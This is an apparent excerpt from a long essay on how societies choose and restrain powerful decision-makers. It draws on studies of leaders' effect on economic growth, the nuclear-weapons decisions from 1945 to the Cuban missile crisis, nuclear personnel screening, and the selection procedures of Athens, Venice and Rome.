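The leaders who did stand out were often not famous. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect on growth. Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions, was the most clearly harmful. Autocrats varied more in quality than democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies was also more erratic, so good autocrats were no easier to identify.

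Even the list of 45 is uncertain, because it often changed when Easterly and Pennings used growth figures from other sources, and some autocracies exaggerate their growth. The method also credits leaders with growth that may be due to finance ministers or central bankers.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a steward through track records, which Goldman considered perhaps the novice's best evidence. Statisticians measure growth every year in nearly every country, but for most past leaders we still can't tell from the data whether they were good for it.

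### Long vetting and outsiders

Gautam Mukunda, who taught at Harvard Business School, argues that many leaders make little difference because of how large organisations choose them. In his account, the people who choose a leader examine the candidates closely for years and drop anyone unusual. The finalists, he explains in *Picking Presidents*, end up so alike that it hardly matters who wins. He calls leaders who come through this process "filtered".

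In *Indispensable Newsletter #2*, Mukunda says that a leader is filtered only if people evaluated the candidate over many years and that evaluation decided who got the job, so experience alone isn't enough. A vice-president who takes over when the president dies may have plenty of experience, but nobody has just compared that person with the alternatives and chosen them for the top job.

*Why Most Leaders Are Replaceable (Even Thomas Jefferson)* (2013) describes how Mukunda tested the theory. For American presidents from George Washington onwards, he recorded how historians ranked them, how much political experience they had beforehand, and how they came to office. If he is right, unfiltered presidents should appear unusually often among both the best and the worst. Abraham Lincoln, whose only previous national office was a two-year term in Congress, is the obvious example of the best.

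Suppose vetted and unvetted leaders are equally good on average, but vetted ones vary only half as much. About 1 in 44 unvetted leaders will be at least two standard deviations better than average, and the same proportion will be at least that much worse. Among vetted leaders, each figure drops to about 1 in 30,000, so vetting would exclude nearly all the exceptionally good leaders along with the exceptionally bad ones.

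Settling for ordinary competence to avoid a disastrous steward may well be sensible when the decision is irreversible, since a society can't replace a disastrous steward in time. It is a mistake if the job requires more than ordinary competence. Vetting can also exclude the wrong people. A ruling party that drops everyone who argues with the leadership will end up with very similar candidates, none of them good at admitting mistakes.

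The theory is also of limited use for choosing people. Whitford and Elkind (2012) point out in *Do presidents need experience?* that it predicts a bigger impact from unfiltered leaders but has more trouble predicting whether that impact will be good or bad. Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012), a review of Mukunda's book *Indispensable*, called the theory intriguing but complained that the book didn't clearly answer the big questions it raised, such as how to evaluate candidates.

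The test also has weaknesses. The United States has had fewer than fifty presidents, and historians who rank them know how things turned out, as Woods did. A crisis may also lead voters to choose an outsider and then give that outsider the chance to become great or terrible. Lincoln might rank much lower if he had governed in a quiet decade. His predecessor, James Buchanan, had spent decades in Congress, diplomacy and the cabinet, yet historians usually rank him near the bottom.

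### Sweden's able and ordinary politicians

If vetting tends to select similar people, a society might have to choose between competent leaders and leaders who resemble the population. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues (2017) found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* that Sweden has largely managed to elect politicians who are both competent and representative of the population.

Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service. The tests covered mental ability, and a psychologist interviewed each man to judge his fitness to lead. Dal Bó and colleagues matched the results to records of who later became a local councillor or a member of parliament. Politicians had scored clearly higher than the population on both measures. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so a comfortable upbringing can't explain the whole difference.

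Yet their parents' incomes and occupations were spread remarkably evenly across Swedish society. Politicians from poorer families were especially able compared with others from similar homes, so the parties could recruit for ability without filling parliament with the children of the rich. Ottinger and Voigtländer contrast this with Europe's hereditary monarchies, whose rulers were never socially representative and were often incompetent.

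In Caselli and Morelli's model, able people stay out of politics because they can earn more elsewhere. That can happen, but the Swedish result indicates that it doesn't have to. Sweden is rich and has little corruption, so other democracies may do worse. The tests also covered few women, and the men took them at about eighteen, long before anyone could have seen how they would use power.

### Presidents who wouldn't leave

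A president nearing the end of a final term has to decide whether to give up power, and a steward might one day face the same decision. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Mila Versteeg and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in office.

Most of these leaders tried to amend the constitution. Others replaced it and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked a court to reinterpret the limit, delayed the election, or installed a successor they expected to control. None of them just ignored the constitution. A written rule may therefore fail to constrain someone who can change it or appoint the people who interpret it.

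About a third of the attempts failed, usually because of widespread public resistance. In Burkina Faso in 2014, crowds set fire to the parliament building on the day its members were due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he resigned the next day after 27 years in power. Courts rarely stopped anyone, though in 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have allowed Álvaro Uribe to seek a third consecutive term.

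Together, these proportions mean that somewhat more than one in five presidents who reached their term limit got around it. Some may have sincerely believed that their countries needed them, and some had considerable public support. About two-thirds of the presidents made no attempt to stay, although some of them may have held back only because they expected to fail. The laboratory finding that people take more when they can take more would suggest many attempts.

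### What counts as success

In the study of monarchs, gaining land counts as part of a ruler's success. Under Maria Theresa, Austria lost Silesia to Prussia but gained territory from Poland, and it ended her reign 7 per cent larger. This growth counts in her favour, but Poland's loss doesn't count against anyone in the main analysis, because Poland isn't one of the 13 states. Able rulers also increased their urban populations mostly by acquiring cities, while the cities they already had grew no faster than under other rulers. They fought fewer foreign wars, and their subjects lived somewhat better, but Woods excluded moral qualities from his ratings as far as he could.

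Growth figures are also an incomplete measure of a leader. Easterly and Pennings point out that a leader can help the economy without improving people's overall welfare, and that many rulers celebrated for their economic success were also notorious tyrants. A leader can also raise growth for a few years by running up debts or exhausting the soil, then leave office before the harm appears. The Swedish tests measured whether young men could solve problems and lead a unit, and an able tyrant could have done well on those too.

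## The case of nuclear weapons

The people who first decided what to do with nuclear weapons left minutes, memoranda and, later, tape recordings, so we can see who chose them, what their government asked them and whether anyone listened to their advice. A few people, mostly working in secret, made choices about a technology that could destroy whole countries, and later generations have had to live with the results.

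### Choosing the advisers

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945, when Harry Truman had been president for less than a month. According to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the committee was to recommend how to use atomic weapons in the war and develop a postwar policy. The Nuclear Museum notes that it met eight times and consisted almost entirely of civilians.

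*The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) lists the committee's members. Stimson was chairman, and his deputy was George Harrison, who ran a life insurance company. James Byrnes represented Truman. The others were an under-secretary of the navy, an assistant secretary of state, and three scientists who ran wartime research: Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. A scientific panel of four physicists advised the committee. They were Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Karl Compton's brother Arthur, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

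Stimson had told Truman he wanted a committee "of particular qualifications", but he chose people who already held high office or helped run the project. Bush, Conant and the four physicists had spent years trying to make the bomb work, so their agreement that America should use it was weaker evidence than agreement among six outsiders would have been.

People got the lesser posts through chance and acquaintance. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, described his appointment in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989). As a young army officer on leave, he asked his old boss whether he knew of any interesting jobs in the Pentagon. He got one, and for two weeks he did not know what it was about.

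On 1 June the committee unanimously recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The target would be a war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses, as Conant had suggested the day before. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reports the historian Barton Bernstein's view that this was an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since the houses would contain women and children.

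It is unclear whether anyone asked the committee if America should use the bomb at all. Arneson told Johnson that Stimson considered this a question for himself and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, to take to the president. Stimson's article calls the committee "entirely advisory" and says that he reached the same conclusions independently. The members seem to have had some influence on how America used the bomb but very little on the decision to use it.

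Even Truman may not have decided much about using the bomb. Burr describes a long argument among historians, some of whom think Truman made a real choice between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that America would use the bomb, and Robert Norris calls his decision one "not to override previous plans". Malloy (2009) points out in *Four Days in May* that the closest thing to a presidential directive is an order that the acting army chief of staff sent on 25 July.

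Stimson's judgement did make a visible difference. The officers who chose the targets wanted to bomb Kyoto, the old imperial capital, and he refused because of its importance to Japanese culture. *Department of the Army Files* includes a July cable from Harrison telling Stimson that all his military advisers in Washington still favoured "your pet city". Stimson held firm, Truman backed him, and Kyoto survived. Nagasaki joined the list of targets at the end of July, more or less in Kyoto's place.

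### The dissenters in Chicago

Some of the project's scientists in Chicago thought that a surprise attack would be a mistake. Seven of them, led by James Franck, sent Stimson a report on 11 June. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Other countries know the basic physics and can find uranium, so secrecy will protect America for only a few years.
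2. Having more bombs than an enemy won't make America safe, because an enemy who fears being outgunned has a reason to strike first.
3. Only an international agreement can therefore prevent nuclear war, and it will depend on trust.
4. Nobody will trust a country that secretly builds such a weapon, drops it on a city and then proposes to ban it.
5. America should first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

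They also argued that if an agreement was hopeless, America should delay the resulting arms race for as long as possible by not showing anyone that the bomb worked.

Stimson's staff passed the question to the scientific panel, which replied on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that they had no special competence in political, social or military problems. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation", including whether Japan might surrender without an invasion (quoted in U.S. Army, 1957).

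The government asked four physicists a question that depended on Japanese politics, and they answered it while admitting they weren't qualified to. That admission would have earned them a good score on a test of wise reasoning, but it didn't change the outcome. On 21 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee sided with the physicists and reaffirmed its own earlier recommendation.

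The panel had also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and asking them for suggestions on how to cooperate. That advice had much less influence. The committee suggested only that Truman mention a new weapon when he met the other Allied leaders in July, and he told Stalin little more than that.

The committee had good reasons to reject a demonstration. A bomb that failed to explode in front of the Japanese would have encouraged them to fight on, and America had only two or three bombs. But Lawrence later recalled that the members had discussed the idea for perhaps ten minutes over lunch on 31 May. One member, Ralph Bard of the navy, later changed his mind and argued unsuccessfully for a warning.

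Few people heard the Chicago scientists' case. More than sixty of them signed a petition to Truman, who seems not to have seen it before the bombs fell. In a poll of about 150 scientists in the laboratory, about two-thirds favoured a demonstration, although according to the U.S. Army's account this could include one on a military target in Japan. *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how censors altered the report by Franck and colleagues in ink. The report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and a censor replaced those words with a milder phrase about military tactics.

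Some of the dissenters' forecasts were accurate. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had been telling people it might take twenty. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, made an even worse forecast, telling Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off.

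But nobody can check the dissenters' main claim, that a demonstration would have ended the war or made an agreement with Stalin more likely. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki and the Soviet declaration of war, and historians still disagree about which mattered more.

After the war, the panel was less modest about its competence. In August, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) gave Stimson their views on national security in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, arguing that safety would have to come from preventing wars, not from better weapons. Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, sent word that an international agreement wasn't practical for the moment and that weapons work should continue at full speed.

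An incident that November shows how much could depend on whether an official made a phone call. Arneson saw an order from Groves's office to destroy Japan's cyclotrons, which were physics research machines that could not have produced a bomb. He thought the order foolish and took it to Harrison, who rang Bush for advice, but Bush had gone home. Arneson suggested trying Oppenheimer in New Mexico, where it was still afternoon. Harrison let the order stand, saying that if Groves wanted it, he could have it. Soldiers destroyed the cyclotrons and dumped the wreckage in the sea, and the American government later apologised.

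### The plan for international control

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to lead a committee on controlling atomic energy. The committee recruited a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company. This time the government asked its advisers an open question and gave them weeks to study it. Oppenheimer was their chief teacher.

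*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspectors could never monitor rival national programmes, because a mine or reactor built for peaceful power also brings a country closer to a bomb. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own and run every dangerous facility, from uranium mines onwards. The transition would happen in stages, with safeguards at each one, so America would keep its bombs for some time while other countries opened their mines and laboratories.

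The idea could persuade sceptics. Andrew McNaughton, a Canadian general who chaired a later United Nations working group on mining, at first believed that countries could safely run their own uranium mines. He changed his mind after about three weeks of studying how easily someone could divert the ore.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added a rule that no great power could use its veto to protect itself from punishment for breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union objected especially to that rule and rejected the whole plan. It wanted all countries to outlaw atomic weapons first, without the inspections America considered essential.

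Byrnes called Baruch the worst appointment he had ever made, according to Arneson, who had joined Baruch's staff by then. About fifteen years later, Baruch unexpectedly telephoned Arneson to ask who had written a memorandum opposing him on the veto. When he was told the name, Baruch said, "You know, he was right."

The argument over the veto probably made no difference. Arneson thought Stalin would have refused anything that required him to open Soviet territory, and that the argument only hid this. Arneson had worked for the American side and so had reason to blame the Soviets, but he admitted that America would also have had difficulties with the plan. The British told him in 1947 that the plan interfered too much with civilian nuclear power, but didn't say that they had already started building their own bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr was urging the American government to offer the Soviet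 Union a fully open exchange of information, but he told Arneson there was no chance the Soviets would accept.

The consultants had produced what may have been the best plan available, and their own government mostly adopted it. The plan still failed because it also needed the consent of a man they could not influence.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether America should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Truman had appointed the committee's nine members under the law that created the commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi and Conant were also members.

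The eight who attended the meeting in October unanimously advised against a crash programme. Six of them thought America should never build the weapon, because using it would kill civilians on a scale no military purpose could justify. Fermi and his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted America to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had signed the Franck Report, but he wrote that he could not bring himself to say America should hold back.

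Conant moved in the other direction. In 1945 he suggested a war plant surrounded by workers' houses as a target, but in 1949 he was among the strongest opponents of a larger bomb. Someone choosing advisers for their restraint, based on what they did in 1945, would have picked Seaborg over Conant.

The commission voted three to two to support the advisers' position. Truman then asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense to consider the matter, and met them on 31 January 1950. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb. They told him yes, and he said that America therefore had no choice.

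The advisers' technical judgment was fairly good. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and America exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952, using a design nobody had thought of in 1949. Their political hope is harder to assess. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and carried on. If he was right, following the advisers' advice would have left America behind for a while. That might have been dangerous, or it might have mattered little because America already had hundreds of ordinary atomic bombs.

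### Removing Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer, to whom Sam Altman has compared himself, lost his place as an adviser in 1954. A former congressional aide had written to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance, and a three-man board held a hearing that lasted nearly four weeks.

The board had to decide whether to trust Oppenheimer with secrets. The charges included his many communist friends in the 1930s and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 to protect one of them. But they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which he had expressed when the government asked for his advice. Edward Teller, who had pushed hardest for that bomb, testified that he wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

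Teller was describing a common way of choosing people. People find it easiest to trust someone whose reasoning they can follow, which usually means someone who thinks like them. Popper expected this habit to make a line of leaders steadily worse if each appointed the next.

All three members of the board found Oppenheimer loyal, but two of them voted against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed by four votes to one. It announced its decision just before his consulting contract was due to run out. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had wanted the hydrogen bomb built and disliked Oppenheimer, and during the case he received FBI reports based on tapped conversations between Oppenheimer and his lawyers. In 2022 the American government cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

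Oppenheimer's lie was a fault, and a careful employer might well have refused him a clearance in 1943. Groves knew about Oppenheimer's communist friends at the time but needed him and kept him on. By 1954 Oppenheimer had held secrets for more than ten years, and there was no good evidence that he had betrayed any. That longer record favored trusting him, and the hearing gave other scientists a reason to hesitate before offering unwelcome advice.

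### Judgement and luck in the missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Two weeks later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked for President John F. Kennedy, praised Kennedy's handling of the crisis as "so matchlessly calibrated". Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missiles, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

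Kennedy secretly recorded most of the meetings with his advisers, so we have unusually good evidence of how they reasoned. On the first day nearly everyone, including Kennedy, expected to attack the missile sites. Because the public didn't yet know about the missiles, Kennedy and his advisers had almost a week to think, and by the end he had settled on a naval blockade. His military chiefs wanted to attack, and one of them, General Curtis LeMay, told him the blockade was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich.

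On 27 October Khrushchev demanded that America remove its missiles from Turkey in return. Most of Kennedy's advisers objected that this would betray an ally. Kennedy kept coming back to the offer, saying that to most people it would "look like a very fair trade", and that evening his brother Robert secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Over several meetings Kennedy had done three things that psychologists would recognise as wise reasoning: he had considered how things looked from Moscow, admitted how little he knew, and looked for a compromise.

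President Kennedy knew the tape was running, unlike most of the others, so he may have been performing a little. The recordings are still far better evidence than memoirs. Robert Kennedy's account of the crisis presents him as a steady voice for restraint, but on the tapes he often argues for force.

The case for luck is that Kennedy's reasoning couldn't account for facts he didn't know. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times as many as American intelligence believed. The troops also had around a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. The Americans learned about most of these weapons only decades later.

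Kennedy also knew nothing about what happened aboard B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. On 27 October, American destroyers were dropping small explosives around it as a signal to surface, and their crews did not know about the warhead. The submarine's batteries were low, its air was foul and the temperature was well above 40 degrees Celsius. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been out of touch with Moscow and thought war might have started. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped talk him out of it.

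In Arkhipov's own account, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane flew over, firing and dropping flares. Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered a dive. A signalman with a searchlight got stuck in the hatch, and during the few seconds' delay Arkhipov realised that the Americans were only signalling. Some other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky ever meant to fire.

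In either version Arkhipov showed good judgement, but he happened to be travelling on B-59 and had not been put there for that purpose. The other three submarines in the group also carried nuclear torpedoes but did not have him aboard.

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, uses "luck" for cases where something other than the intended safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion. A country is lucky if it survives because a signalman got stuck, or because an officer disobeyed an order he was required to obey. Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials who credit such escapes to good management become overconfident about the next crisis.

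A rough calculation supports his point about outcomes. Suppose a wise president would avoid war in 90 per cent of crises like this one, and an ordinary president in 60 per cent. Someone who, before the crisis, gave Kennedy a 20 per cent chance of being wise should raise it to only about 27 per cent after learning that there was no war, because most ordinary presidents would have avoided war too.

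Kennedy's judgement still mattered. He refused an air strike when most of the advisers present wanted one, and he declined to retaliate on 27 October after Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American plane. An invasion would have faced the weapons he didn't know about. He also needed luck, because some decisions never reached him. Eighteen months earlier, he had approved the failed invasion of Cuba by exiles, which helped persuade Khrushchev to send the missiles, so anyone assessing him in 1961 would have had good grounds to rate his judgement poorly.

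### Screening the people who handle the weapons

The American armed forces screen everyone who guards nuclear weapons, maintains them or could help to launch them. The Personnel Reliability Program, as the system is called, dates from the early 1960s. Before someone starts work, an officer interviews them and reviews their security investigation, service record and medical history, including their mental health. The officer looks for dependability, emotional stability and a good attitude to the job. Drug use, heavy drinking, serious debt, crime and carelessness can disqualify someone.

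The checks continue afterwards. Commanders watch their staff, and colleagues must report anything worrying. A doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller may have to tell the patient's unit, which can take the patient off nuclear duty for a few days. A rule also requires at least two qualified people to be present with a weapon, each able to spot a mistake by the other.

In the late 1970s the programme covered about 115,000 people and removed roughly 5,000 of them a year, or a little over 4 per cent. All of them had passed the screening when they started. If everyone faced the same risk each year, about 36 per cent would lose their certification within ten years. Many were very young, and some lost their certification for fairly minor reasons, so the figure is weak evidence of how older officials would do. But it suggests that the programme relies at least as much on removing people as on choosing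 them well.

The system for screening and monitoring nuclear personnel has also missed a good deal. In 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber that flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about a day and a half. In 2014 the air force found that more than ninety missile officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. In 2016 investigators discovered that some of the airmen who guarded missiles in Wyoming were using LSD. In the last two cases, colleagues who should have reported the misconduct were involved in it.

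Strict screening also gives people a reason not to see a psychiatrist, because doing so could lose them their job. Employers' tests predict ordinary job performance only moderately well, and this screening has to predict very rare disasters. No unauthorised person is known to have set off an American nuclear weapon, but much of the reason is that the weapons have locks and codes.

The programme screens for people who will carry out a proper order promptly and won't act without one. It doesn't screen for good judgement about whether to launch, which is supposed to come from the president.

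### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Harold Hering, an air force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. He had learned how crews confirm that an order is genuine, and he asked how he could know that the order came from "a sane president". Richard Nixon was then at risk of losing office over the Watergate scandal, although Hering said he wasn't thinking of any particular president.

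The air force took Hering off the course. Its lawyers argued that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being with a conscience. A board found that he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The air force discharged him after more than twenty years' service, and he became a lorry driver.

The air force had a point that two officers in a bunker can't examine a president's state of mind, and that an enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought they would try. But Hering was asking whether anybody higher up checked, and nobody had to. Anyone who became president could order a launch, without the clean medical record required of a junior airman who guarded a missile.

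This arrangement began as a check on the military. Under the order of 25 July 1945, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so Nagasaki needed no new decision from Truman. The day after that bombing, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. He and his successors wanted to keep the decision away from generals, and they gave much less thought to the danger a president might pose.

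In a 1943 agreement, America promised not to use the bomb against anyone without Britain's consent. Britain consented on 4 July 1945, before the first bomb test, so this check did not slow the decision. When Acheson told a congressional committee about the promise in 1947, several members walked out in anger, and American negotiators soon negotiated an end to it.

Today the president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone has attacked first. The president would normally consult senior officials and commanders, but doesn't need the agreement of any of them, including the Secretary of Defense. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, as a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces told the Senate in 2017. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he didn't know exactly. Land-based missiles could launch within minutes of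 the order.

The best argument for sole authority is speed. If enemy missiles were on their way, a president might have less than ten minutes to respond, which is too little time to consult Congress. That argument doesn't apply to a first strike, when there is usually time to consult someone else. Since 2016, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a law that would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war, but Congress hasn't passed it.

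Other reformers would require the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General to confirm that an order to strike first was genuine and legal. But the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. In October 1973, around the time Hering asked his question, Nixon ordered his Attorney General to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the president. The Attorney General and his deputy resigned instead, but the third official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening.

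## Procedures built to choose and restrain decision-makers

Nixon could dismiss officials who stood in his way, and Roman emperors could have such officials killed. Other institutions have tried to give decision-makers less control over the people who check them. A procedure can apply before someone holds power, while they hold it, or afterwards. For example, a family hiring a carer for a grandfather might check her references, visit unannounced while she works for him, and review his bank statements when she leaves.

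### Athens

Athens used all three kinds of precaution in the fourth century BC, according to Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*. Each year the city chose its council of 500 by lot, and most of the officials who handled routine business. Nobody could hold an ordinary office more than once or sit on the council more than twice. The council's president kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries for one night and one day, and could never hold the post again.

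Athens used lots to fill jobs that most citizens could do, but elected officials whose jobs required skill, including its generals, the military treasurer and the superintendent of springs. This was presumably because an incompetent person in charge of the army or the water could do a lot of damage in a year. Voters could also re-elect generals as often as they liked.

Everyone had to pass an examination before taking office. The examiners asked the nine senior officials, called archons, who their grandparents were and whether they treated their parents well, paid their taxes and had served in the army. Anybody present could then make an accusation. Even if nobody did, all the examiners had to vote, in case a dishonest man had got rid of his accusers. None of the questions tested ability. The examination served to rule people out, like the screening of people who handle nuclear weapons.

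Ten times a year, the citizens' Assembly voted on whether officials were doing their jobs properly. A general who lost the vote stood trial, and went back to his command if the jury acquitted him. At the end of their term, officials handed their accounts to auditors chosen by lot. Anyone convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes had to repay ten times the amount. An official who stole 100 drachmas would profit on average only if his chance of conviction was below one in ten.

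People tried to cheat the lottery too. Local districts once drew the lots for some offices and sold the places, so Athens moved most of those draws to the larger tribes. Athens even drew lots to choose the man who hung up the jurors' name tickets, because someone who held the job permanently might have learned to tamper with them.

The Athenians had much weaker protection against their own mistakes. In 406 BC, after a naval victory at Arginusae, the Assembly condemned the generals in a single vote for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors. According to Aristotle, some of those generals hadn't been in the battle. The Athenians executed six and soon regretted it. The Assembly also rejected a Spartan peace offer after the politician Cleophon, drunk and wearing his breastplate, spoke against it, and the next year Athens lost its fleet. Citizens could prosecute someone for proposing an illegal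 motion, but nobody could audit the voters, who were a minority of the population because women, slaves and foreigners had no say.

### Electing the doge of Venice

Venice put more effort into the moment of choice than perhaps any other state. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, its nobles elected their head of state, the doge, in ten rounds. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets them out:

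| Round | What happened | Approval needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A lottery picked 30 members of the Great Council | – |
| 2 | A lottery reduced the 30 to 9 | – |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | A lottery reduced the 40 to 12 | – |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | A lottery reduced the 25 to 9 | – |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | A lottery reduced the 45 to 11 | – |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41 | 9 of 11 |
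| 10 | The 41 elected the doge | 25 of 41 |

No group could include two members of the same family, and electors couldn't vote on their own relatives. The Venetians also kept the electors shut away from everyone else.

The lotteries made it hard to know whom to bribe. The electorate had about 480 members in 1268, so a noble who took money beforehand had about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the first group of nine. The votes between the lotteries took account of merit and popularity, which a pure lottery would have ignored. Because the groups needed about three-quarters of their members to agree, a few small factions couldn't combine to outvote the largest one.

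Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, worked out how this affected bribery. They assumed that voters belonged to one of two factions and stayed loyal to it. The composition of the first group of nine then matters most, because a large faction with seven of those nine seats could control every later vote. If a faction has a share q of a large electorate, its chance of winning is

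sum over i from 0 to 9 of aᵢ × C(9, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)⁹⁻ⁱ

Here aᵢ is the chance of winning with exactly i of the nine seats, and the part after it is the chance of getting exactly i seats. The chance of winning is zero with two seats or fewer, about 20 per cent with three, 39 with four, 61 with five, and 80 with six. Winning is certain with seven or more.

Under a simple majority vote, someone who bought just over half the voters would be sure to win. By this formula, he would need to buy about 83 per cent of them for a 95 per cent chance of winning. But buying a quarter of them would give him about a 12 per cent chance, compared with none under majority voting. The procedure therefore made a near-certain win more expensive to buy and a small chance of winning cheaper. That trade-off was good if the main danger was one rich family taking over the state, but bad if even a small chance of a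 terrible doge was unacceptable.

The procedure also gave nobles reasons to cooperate. A minority with 29 per cent of the votes had a better than even chance of reaching a stage where neither side could get its way without negotiating. If a new doge divided a fixed reward among his supporters, each supporter's expected share was largest in a faction of about 357 of the 480 voters. Under majority voting, it would have been largest in a faction of just over half the voters, which would have had no reason to win over anyone else.

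The procedure had weak points. An official drew the lots at first, and from 1328 a boy drew them. A nobleman had to choose the first boy he saw after praying at St Mark's on election day, so a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot. Tactical voting could also affect the result. In 1423 Francesco Foscari got 17 of the 41 votes in one ballot and 26 in the next, reportedly because his supporters had pretended to back a candidate nobody wanted.

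Mowbray and Gollmann designed a version with seven rounds instead of ten that would have given almost the same results, and they suspect that the length was partly for show. A long public ritual may have helped the losers accept the winner, which was valuable in a city where the alternative was fighting in the streets.

Once elected, a doge served for life but had little freedom. He had to pay some state expenses himself, and the law stopped him from profiting from his office. He couldn't open letters from foreign governments without his councillors present. When he died, a committee tightened the oath his successor would swear. From the sixteenth century, another committee investigated the dead doge's conduct and could make his heirs pay for any wrongdoing. In 1355 the Venetians beheaded Doge Marino Faliero for plotting to make himself a prince. A century later they forced Foscari out after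 34 years in office.

Venice avoided becoming a hereditary monarchy. Six doges succeeded their own fathers before the election rules of 1268, and none did afterwards. The rules can't fully explain this, because the practice had ended two centuries earlier, when doges lost the right to appoint a co-ruler who would succeed them. The rules also didn't open the office to everyone, as the 75 doges elected under them shared only 44 surnames.

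The rival republic of Genoa also used an elaborate mixture of votes and lotteries from 1528. Molinari simulated it in *Much ado about nothing* and found it too biased to have brought peace among the nobles. Molinari also points out that Genoa's clans were stronger and less willing to cooperate than Venice's. So complicated rules alone don't produce fair results, and Venice's success may owe a good deal to nobles who already wanted the rules to work.

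### Rome's adopted emperors

Rome had a run of able rulers with hardly any procedure. The emperor Nerva, who came to power in AD 96, adopted a successful general, Trajan, as his son and heir. Trajan was followed by Hadrian, Antoninus Pius, and then Marcus Aurelius, a philosopher whose private notes people still read for advice. Each became emperor through adoption, and historians have traditionally ranked the period among the best-governed in Roman history.

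These four good successions are weak evidence against Popper's fear that leaders who choose their successors will choose worse and worse ones. The choices were less deliberate than they look. Nerva adopted Trajan soon after his own guards had humiliated him, when he badly needed a general with an army. Some Romans suspected that Trajan's widow had invented Hadrian's adoption. Hadrian's first choice of heir died before him. Moreover, a method that works only 80 per cent of the time would still produce four good successions in a row about two times in five.

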